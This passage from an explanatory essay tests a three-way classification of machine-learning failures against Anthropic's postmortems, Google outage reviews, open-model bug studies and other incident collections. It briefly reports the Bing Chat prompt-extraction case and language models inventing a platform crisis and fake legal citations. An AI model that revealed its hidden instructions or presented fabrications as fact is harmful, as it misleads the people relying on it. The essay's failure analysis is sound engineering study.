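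Replaying a request means running what the live system received through the code that prepares training data, then comparing the two sets of feature values and scores. A difference is strong evidence of skew and usually shows which feature to fix. A match doesn't prove the code is correct, because both versions may have the same fault. If the company uses its severity script in both training and serving, the script will give the reworded "Critical" option the lowest severity both times. Someone should also trace a few tickets by hand, from the form the customer filled in to the numbers the model received. Language models often answer the same request differently each time, so a team has to compare many of their answers.

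A rollback is more informative if the company sends a random half of its tickets to the old version and keeps the rest on the new one, because a comparison of this week with last week would also reflect any change in the customers. If the old version does better, the team knows what triggered the failure but not what kind it is. The change might have contained a bug or been designed to improve a bad metric, or it might have been a sensible edit that exposed an older weakness, like the permissions change before Cloudflare's outage. When the harm is serious, the company should roll back first and do the other checks later.

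Retraining before these two checks can make things worse. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a detector based on the error rate may not distinguish corrupted data from a real concept shift, but a model retrained on corrupted data learns the corruption. They built a system that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. It did not perform best overall when they compared it with six simpler policies on 13 data streams.

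When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage for new models improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, even though it also removed the ability to roll back. At higher retraining costs, the full system beat three common policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs. A ticket company that pays $2,000 to retrain and $5 per error is far above the one-error threshold, but these results don't guarantee that it would benefit from the full system.

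The next two checks work best together. Suppose reweighting the old test data to the current mix gives an estimated error of 9.2%, up from 3.8%. The company then labels 400 recent tickets and finds that the model got 60 wrong, or 15%. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the change in mix can't explain the whole rise. If the sample had shown 10%, the company could reasonably have stopped investigating and reweighted its training data. Before concluding that customers have changed, it should check that the people who assign the labels still follow the same rules.

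A similar problem can affect a feature. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks the credit records of a whole population, which adds one enquiry to everybody's file. A model that uses recent enquiries as a sign of risk will then give everyone a higher risk score, although nobody's circumstances have changed. The shift looks the same in a drift statistic as a real change in the borrowers. The remedy is to stop counting that lender's enquiries.

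Labels can't reveal a metric gap, because they are part of the problem. If the first four checks find nothing and customers are still unhappy, the company needs a human audit of its tickets. The audit may be worth doing even when an earlier check has found a fault, since a system can fail in more than one way at once.

### Anthropic's overlapping faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when users complained about Claude, and it found three separate causes each time. The first is the September 2025 postmortem. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers Anthropic's programming tool and two related products in March and April 2026.

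| Fault | Introduced | Fix or reversal | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Engineering fault |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Engineering fault |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Technical debt |
| Lower default for reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Metric gap |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Engineering fault |
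| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Metric gap |

The routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

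The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally made text likely that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or code might contain an obvious error.

A workaround for another problem had hidden the compiler bug. To write a word, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. This exposed the compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words give completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one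 request and fail on the next.

All three faults belong in the last bracket of the accounting identity, because the system that ran differed from the one Anthropic had designed. Only the compiler bug arguably fits the narrow definition of technical debt, since the workaround made a later change more dangerous. But the workaround was reasonable, another team maintained the compiler, and the engineers triggered the failure by trying to remove the debt. The misrouting could also be called a data mismatch, because the servers received shorter requests than they were set up for, but it was fixed by correcting the routing, and new training data wouldn't have helped.

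Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says the benchmarks didn't reveal the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem would also have been hard to detect because it affected only a small share of requests. If Claude normally solves 70% of a 500-task benchmark, chance typically shifts the score by up to two points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would fall by less than 0.6 points.

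User reports were also hard to interpret. They seemed to contradict each other because the three faults affected different models and platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change. Anthropic has since developed tests that better separate working from broken versions, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Continuous testing resembles the replay check and could catch misrouting that a test on a correctly configured server would miss.

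The 2026 faults were less alike. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium reasoning had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Most users kept the default, though they could change it. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. This failure is closest to a metric gap, because the tests detected the loss but made it look acceptable. Another reasonable reading is that no metric was wrong and Anthropic misjudged what its users wanted.

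The second change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code should have cleared Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Judging by Anthropic's account, this was an ordinary coding error, although a conversation with missing reasoning is also unusual input for the model.

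The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Comparing the stored conversation with what the model received on each turn would probably have exposed the missing text sooner, but only if someone had replayed a session that had been idle.

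The last change was a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final answer, unless a task required more. Weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. The first tests were used to measure coding quality but missed part of it, so this too looks like a metric gap. But the classification depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the designed system, which puts the loss in the middle bracket of the identity, or as a later change to the running system, which puts it in the last bracket.

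Anthropic plans to run broad tests on every model for each change to this prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. It will also keep removing lines to measure their effects. Removing them one at a time could still miss some harm, because Anthropic says the instruction damaged coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

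## How well the classification sorts real failures

A classification can still be useful if one case, such as Anthropic's instruction to write less, is hard to place. But if most failures were this hard to place, sorting them into three kinds would not help a team with a broken system.

### What a good classification has to do

A classification of failures should cover every case, and its classes shouldn't overlap. Different people should put the same failure in the same class, and that class should indicate how to fix the failure.

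A classification can pass most of these tests and still be useless. Suppose the ticket company sorts its failures by the weekday they began on. Every failure fits exactly one class, and everyone with the same records agrees on which, but knowing that a fault began on a Tuesday rarely helps anyone fix it. A class called "other" likewise guarantees complete coverage without explaining anything.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two engineers separately sort the same 50 failures:

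| | Second engineer: data mismatch | Second engineer: metric gap | Second engineer: technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: data mismatch | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| First engineer: metric gap | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| First engineer: technical debt | 7 | 0 | 13 |

They agree on 33 failures, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.66. Each engineer uses the three labels for 40%, 20% and 40% of the failures. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement $p_e$ would be $0.4^2+0.2^2+0.4^2=0.36$. Kappa is then

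$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.66-0.36}{1-0.36}\approx 0.47.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It depends on how common each class is. With only two classes, if both engineers put 90% of failures in the same class, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44.

In the table, 13 of the 17 disagreements are between data mismatch and technical debt. If the engineers agreed to count any fault in the company's own code as technical debt, and this settled all 13, kappa would rise to 0.87 without anyone learning anything new about the failures. A high kappa means that people apply the definitions in the same way, but the definitions may still not pick out differences that matter.

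### Failures that aren't about machine learning

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of the largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines at Google. They asked whether each outage was specific to machine learning, and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed across many computers. Most of the outages weren't specific to machine learning.

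The numbers come from other engineers' accounts of the review. According to Huyen's course notes, also published online as *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. Some came from errors in scheduling the pipeline's tasks, and others from errors in joining data from several sources. McGlohon, another Google engineer, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40% in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*.

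These figures don't quite match, since 36 of 96 is 37.5%. However, "inherent to" may be a stricter test than "directly related". By McGlohon's figures, at least 30% of the outages belonged to neither group. Both accounts still support the main finding that most outages had causes outside machine learning.

Some of the 60 ordinary failures among the 96 may still fit one of the three kinds. A faulty join, for example, is an ordinary bug, but it can give the live model inputs unlike its training data, which is a distribution mismatch. The review also covers only outages, so it probably undercounts both data mismatches and metric gaps. If a model's predictions got slightly worse for a year while the pipeline kept running, there would be no outage to record. Huyen expects the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the surrounding tools mature.

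Ordinary faults are also common among people who run open language models, which anyone can download. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, began with 5,302 reports that users had filed on the official pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models before late April 2025. A search for words such as "error", "crash" and "slow" left 2,176 candidates, and after reading these the researchers kept 705 confirmed failures:

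| Root cause | Failures | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 | 45% | Two software libraries have incompatible versions |
| User configuration and usage | 181 | 26% | A user sets the maximum input length too high for the available memory |
| Software defects | 101 | 14% | The code mishandles the markers that structure a conversation |
| Data and input | 83 | 12% | The software doesn't support a model's compressed number format |
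| Unknown | 20 | 3% | The report leaves out necessary details |

(The paper's text gives 179 configuration failures, but only the 181 in its table bring the total to 705.)

The "data and input" class has little to do with data mismatch, despite its name. Of its 83 failures, 66 concerned numerical precision or the compressed formats that let large models run on cheaper hardware, and the other 17 were damaged files. The failures closest to data mismatch are 37 software defects that involved conversation markers, a possible source of training-serving skew.

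Unsurprisingly, none of the five classes corresponds to a metric gap, because a company that trains a model on a badly chosen label has no reason to report a bug to the makers of Llama. The search terms also favoured faults that users could see, and 61% of the 705 failures were crashes. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned Qwen. The study is good evidence about what goes wrong when people install and adapt open models, but much weaker evidence about systems that have been running for months.

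How poorly the three-way classification does on these counts depends on what its third kind includes. If the third kind includes everything in the last bracket of the accounting identity, the classification covers most of Google's 60 ordinary outages and many of the failures that Yu and colleagues studied. If the third kind includes only technical debt in the narrow Dagstuhl sense, an overloaded server, a wrong setting or a shortage of memory usually fits none of the three kinds. The broad reading covers many more failures, but a team that labels a failure an "engineering fault" learns little more than that something in the system is broken.

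### Two collections of quieter failures

Researchers have to choose cases differently to find failures that don't stop a system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a personal assistant that Wu operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its results to Wu through chat apps. In every case, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while all its automatic checks looked healthy.

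Wu sorted the failures by how each error escaped notice:

- forgotten operating steps and misleading diagnostic tools: 8
- errors that a program hid or stripped of their cause: 5
- wrong assumptions in the design: 4
- errors that a language model turned into plausible fiction: 4
- quirks of the computer or operating system: 1

Only plausible fiction is specific to systems that generate language. In one of the other cases, a new analysis job passed all its tests but never ran, because someone had to add it to the schedule by hand and forgot. A silent failure is therefore weak evidence that the model is at fault. The collection can't show how common silent failures are, since Wu included only silent ones, and about 70% of them were found because a person read the assistant's output, which a less attentive owner might not have done.

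Of the 50 incidents Bajaj collected from many organisations, 36 are public and 14 are synthetic composites based on anonymised patterns from companies. The public incidents comprise 13 failures of safety and compliance, 10 of integration between the model and its application, five of evaluation, four of infrastructure and four of model drift. The sixth class, operational failures, contains six composites and no public incidents. Bajaj added the composites to fill out the classes and sensibly leaves them out of the main frequency claims, but invented cases can't be used to test whether the classification covers real failures.

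The public cases raise a different question about which failures to count. In one, false accounting records from the British Post Office's Horizon system led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not machine learning. The case is a useful warning about trusting a computer's output, but a count of AI failures depends partly on whether it includes such cases.

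### How far people agree

Yu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that labellers agree. Six researchers wrote definitions and practised on 50 reports until they applied the definitions consistently. Two of the six then independently labelled each of the 705 failures, and kappa was above 0.92 for symptoms, causes and stage of use. The team designed the classes so that every failure would fit exactly one. This rule is reasonable for counting, but it also guaranteed that the classes would not overlap in their data.

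Bajaj reports a perfect kappa of 1.00. An engineer at Meta received the six definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, and chose the same class as Bajaj every time. Bajaj cites a paper by this engineer and discloses the connection. The connection is a reason for caution, but the small sample would be a problem even with an independent rater. Two raters who agree on 86% of such incidents overall would still agree on all 20 in about one sample in twenty. With the 21% chance agreement that Bajaj calculated, 86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82, which is still good.

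The engineer also called four of the 20 cases ambiguous. Two involved false legal advice or citations, which could count as a fault in the model or as a failure of compliance. Both raters sorted them by consequence. Sorting this way makes agreement easier, but it mixes causes and consequences in one list, so a single event can fit two classes. Bajaj also wrote a program that matched the author's labels for 49 of the 50 incidents, but Bajaj had developed its rules on those incidents, so the result adds little evidence.

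Wu reports no kappa. The system's two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the failures, and Claude also helped write the account of each one. The five classes needed no changes for the last nine incidents, which is mildly encouraging, although the same two operators had devised the classes and decided whether each new case fitted.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on these three kinds of failure. The Anthropic faults suggest that engineers would often disagree about whether a failure was a data mismatch or technical debt, and whether it was a metric gap or a bad decision, unless they first agreed on rules for borderline cases.

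### Six incidents

The table sorts six cases from these studies into the three kinds. The cases illustrate a range of problems but don't show how often each occurs.

| Incident | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Waymo car made an error in unusual lighting (Bajaj) | Data mismatch | The test data didn't cover such lighting, and the training data probably had the same gap |
| A model tuned for MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, got worse in real use (Bajaj) | Metric gap | The benchmark score rose while the model became less useful |
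| An assistant sent messages with their fields in the wrong places (Wu) | Technical debt | A program expected each line of a model's answer in a fixed position, and the model sometimes left one out |
| An assistant reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Wu) | **Two:** data mismatch and technical debt | Error messages reached the model in place of the notes it was meant to analyse |
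| A user's program crashed when it tried to load a model saved for two processors onto one (Yu and colleagues) | **None** | The user chose the wrong setting |
| A lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Bajaj) | **None** | The lawyer relied on the answer without checking it |

The invented crisis began with a malformed character in text that the assistant had collected from the web. A nightly job that searches about 290 notes for common themes sent a request to the language model, but the character cut the request short and caused an error. The job's logging function wrote the error to the same output stream as the results, so the next step stored the error messages as findings. The job then sent a second request for the model to connect the findings, and the model wrote a confident analysis of trouble at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

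This failure is a data mismatch because the model received inputs unlike the ones its designers intended. But retraining it on error messages would have been an odd repair. Wu's most important fix was a small code change that sent the diagnostic messages to a separate stream. If engineers sort failures by what repairs them, this one belongs with the engineering faults.

Putting each failure into one class also hides how causes combine. Wu divides a typical failure into a trigger, a flaw that spreads the damage and a gap that hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger and the shared output stream spread the damage. Wu considers repairing only the trigger cosmetic, because another malformed character will always turn up.

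Even where the table gives a failure only one label, that label is open to argument. The false citations could be called a metric gap if the model's training rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance. That label might be useful to the company that trains the model. The law firm can't change the training, so its remedy is to look up every case before filing.

### Other ways to divide the field

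Several classifications sort failures by where they arise. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) groups them by stage of work, from managing data and training a model to verifying and deploying it. It also covers concerns that affect every stage, such as security and law. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) groups 15 problems by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, the prompt and context it receives, or the tools and software around it.

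Sorting failures by location helps a manager decide whom to call, but a fault can begin in one part of a system and cause harm in another. The ticket company's severity script was part of data preparation, failed because a web form changed, and caused damage in serving. Wu's first draft also sorted failures by location, but Wu abandoned that approach because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs, and one automatic check for it could protect them all.

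Programmers may want a narrower classification. Humbatova and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020) divides faults into those involving model structure, inputs, training, use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. This list can help programmers find a faulty line of code quickly, but it would miss most of the harm from a badly chosen label. It may also become outdated. Yu and colleagues found that mistakes in hand-written network layers, once a major cause of failure, had become less important because most users now start from a ready-made model.

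Systems in which several language models work together can fail in ways that a single model can't. According to Wu's summary, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 recorded attempts at tasks across seven software frameworks, with agreement between annotators at a kappa of 0.88. They grouped these into problems with the specification, misalignment between agents and poor checking of the results. Suppose one agent at the ticket company sends a case to a senior engineer while another closes it as a duplicate. Each agent may have good data, a sensible goal and clean code, and the failure lies in how they coordinate. This could be called an engineering fault, but "misalignment between agents" describes it better.

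Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, start from the question of whether a product works at all. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, which no system could perform
- engineering failures, in design, implementation or missing safety features
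- failures after deployment, including attacks and unexpected interactions
- communication failures, in which someone falsified, overstated or misrepresented what the product could do

Raji and colleagues focused on the product and chose to leave out failures in the surrounding infrastructure, which made up much of Google's record. A study of public harm and a study of engineers' outages can therefore differ widely on what usually goes wrong, and both can be right about the cases they cover.

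Their broader classes are also easier for an outsider to apply. They describe MIDAS, a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One man had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An outsider can see from this that the system failed, but would need access to it to tell whether the cause was unfamiliar data, a bad label or a faulty script.

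Two classifications from AI safety research come closer to the three kinds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, discusses accidents that arise when a system has the wrong objective, when checking the true objective often would take too many resources, or when a system behaves badly while learning or in unfamiliar conditions. The first two correspond roughly to metric gaps, and unfamiliar conditions are a form of data mismatch. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers divided the field into specification (defining the system's purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system once it is running).

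*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) also uses robustness as one of its two main ideas, along with reliability. So many researchers separate the choice of goal from performance in new conditions that the distinction is probably useful. Neither of the two safety divisions has a class for old scripts that nobody maintains. DeepMind's assurance would help a team find such a script, but assurance is work that people need to do, while technical debt is a condition of the system.

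### What the three kinds leave out

In an attack, someone chooses inputs to make the system fail. Soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users extracted its hidden instructions and got it to abandon its intended persona. The case resembles a data mismatch because these inputs were presumably unlike most of the training data. However, attackers study a system to find its weak points, unlike the customers in the ticket model example who buy a new phone app. If a company retrains on last month's attacks, the attackers can try something else, so the company also needs to limit what the system can reveal or do when an attack succeeds.

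A system can be misused without failing. A language model may correctly interpret a swindler's request for a persuasive letter and write one that scores well on every measure of writing quality. The harm comes from the user's purpose, so the remedies include restricting access, refusing some requests and watching for suspicious patterns of use.

Any classification based on repair has trouble with impossible tasks, because they can't be repaired. Raji and colleagues include attempts to infer a person's character from their face, where they see no plausible connection between the data and the prediction. Even if the label is a bad proxy for character, a better one wouldn't help if the photograph doesn't contain information about character. The right response is to withdraw the product. Other cases are less clear, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments for impossibility rest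 on contested philosophical or moral grounds.

Ordinary infrastructure faults, such as broken hardware and overloaded servers, need the same repairs in machine-learning systems as in any other software. They fit the third kind only if that kind is read broadly.

The harm a model causes can also change with how much people rely on its outputs. Suppose the ticket system misses 12 customers in serious trouble each day, and support staff notice half of them when they read the tickets, so six go without help. After a few months, the staff come to trust the scores and stop looking for mistakes, so all 12 go without help. The model's errors, the data, the metric and the code are all unchanged.

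Who should check the output depends on the case. The lawyer could have looked up the six citations. But when an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, he had little reason to doubt the airline's own website. A tribunal held the airline liable. Warning customers to be careful would have been a poor fix, and Bajaj recommends checking such answers against the policy before anyone sees them.

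### A short list can still guide repairs

The three kinds are therefore not a complete classification of what can go wrong. They could still be worth using, because a team with a failing system needs to know which causes it is likely to overlook and what to do about each one.

Wu's record gives some support to this reply. Wu examined whether the system's automatic checks could have caught the first 15 failures beforehand. They wouldn't have fully caught any, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases the checks had missed the failure because nobody had thought of that type of problem. But the checks added afterwards gave at least partial protection against a repeat of 13 of the 15, so an incomplete list of known causes was still useful, mainly against repeats. The same two operators judged these results, and the record covers only a few months, so a longer test could be less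 favourable.

The number of failures a cause produces also isn't a good measure of how much attention it deserves. In Bajaj's collection, the median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for evaluation failures. Both medians rest on a handful of incidents, but it is plausible that evaluation failures take longer to detect, because a server crash is usually obvious. The three kinds focus on causes that are easy to miss, so they might account for much of the lasting harm even if they covered only a minority of failures.

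The classification works only if each class leads to a different action. Some rival classes do this poorly, such as Bajaj's "model drift", which includes both a supplier's unannounced change to its model and a change in what customers ask. Pinning the model version might address the first but would not help with the second. The three kinds of failure separate these cases, but data mismatch has a similar weakness because it includes both covariate shift and concept shift, which need different remedies.

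The class of a failure also doesn't determine who should repair it. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021), a talk about reliability engineering at Google, calls this an unsolved question. Model developers seem suited to handling poor predictions because they know what the model should do. Reliability engineers better understand the systems around the model, and once a model is stable, its quality often suffers because of faults in those systems, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong serving configuration. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) adds that machine-learning systems tend to span whole organisations, so the person who can fix a fault may work in a department that has never heard of the model.

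A team can avoid some of these difficulties by asking three separate questions about each failure instead of assigning it to one kind, much as Papasian and Underwood asked two about each outage. Did the data differ from the training data? Did the metric fail to reflect the goal? Did something in the system make the fault more likely or the repair slower? The invented crisis would get two yeses, and the lawyer's brief might get none. If the ticket company recorded the answers for every failure, engineers who saw three noes would know to look for an attack, a broken server or a person who trusted the score too much.
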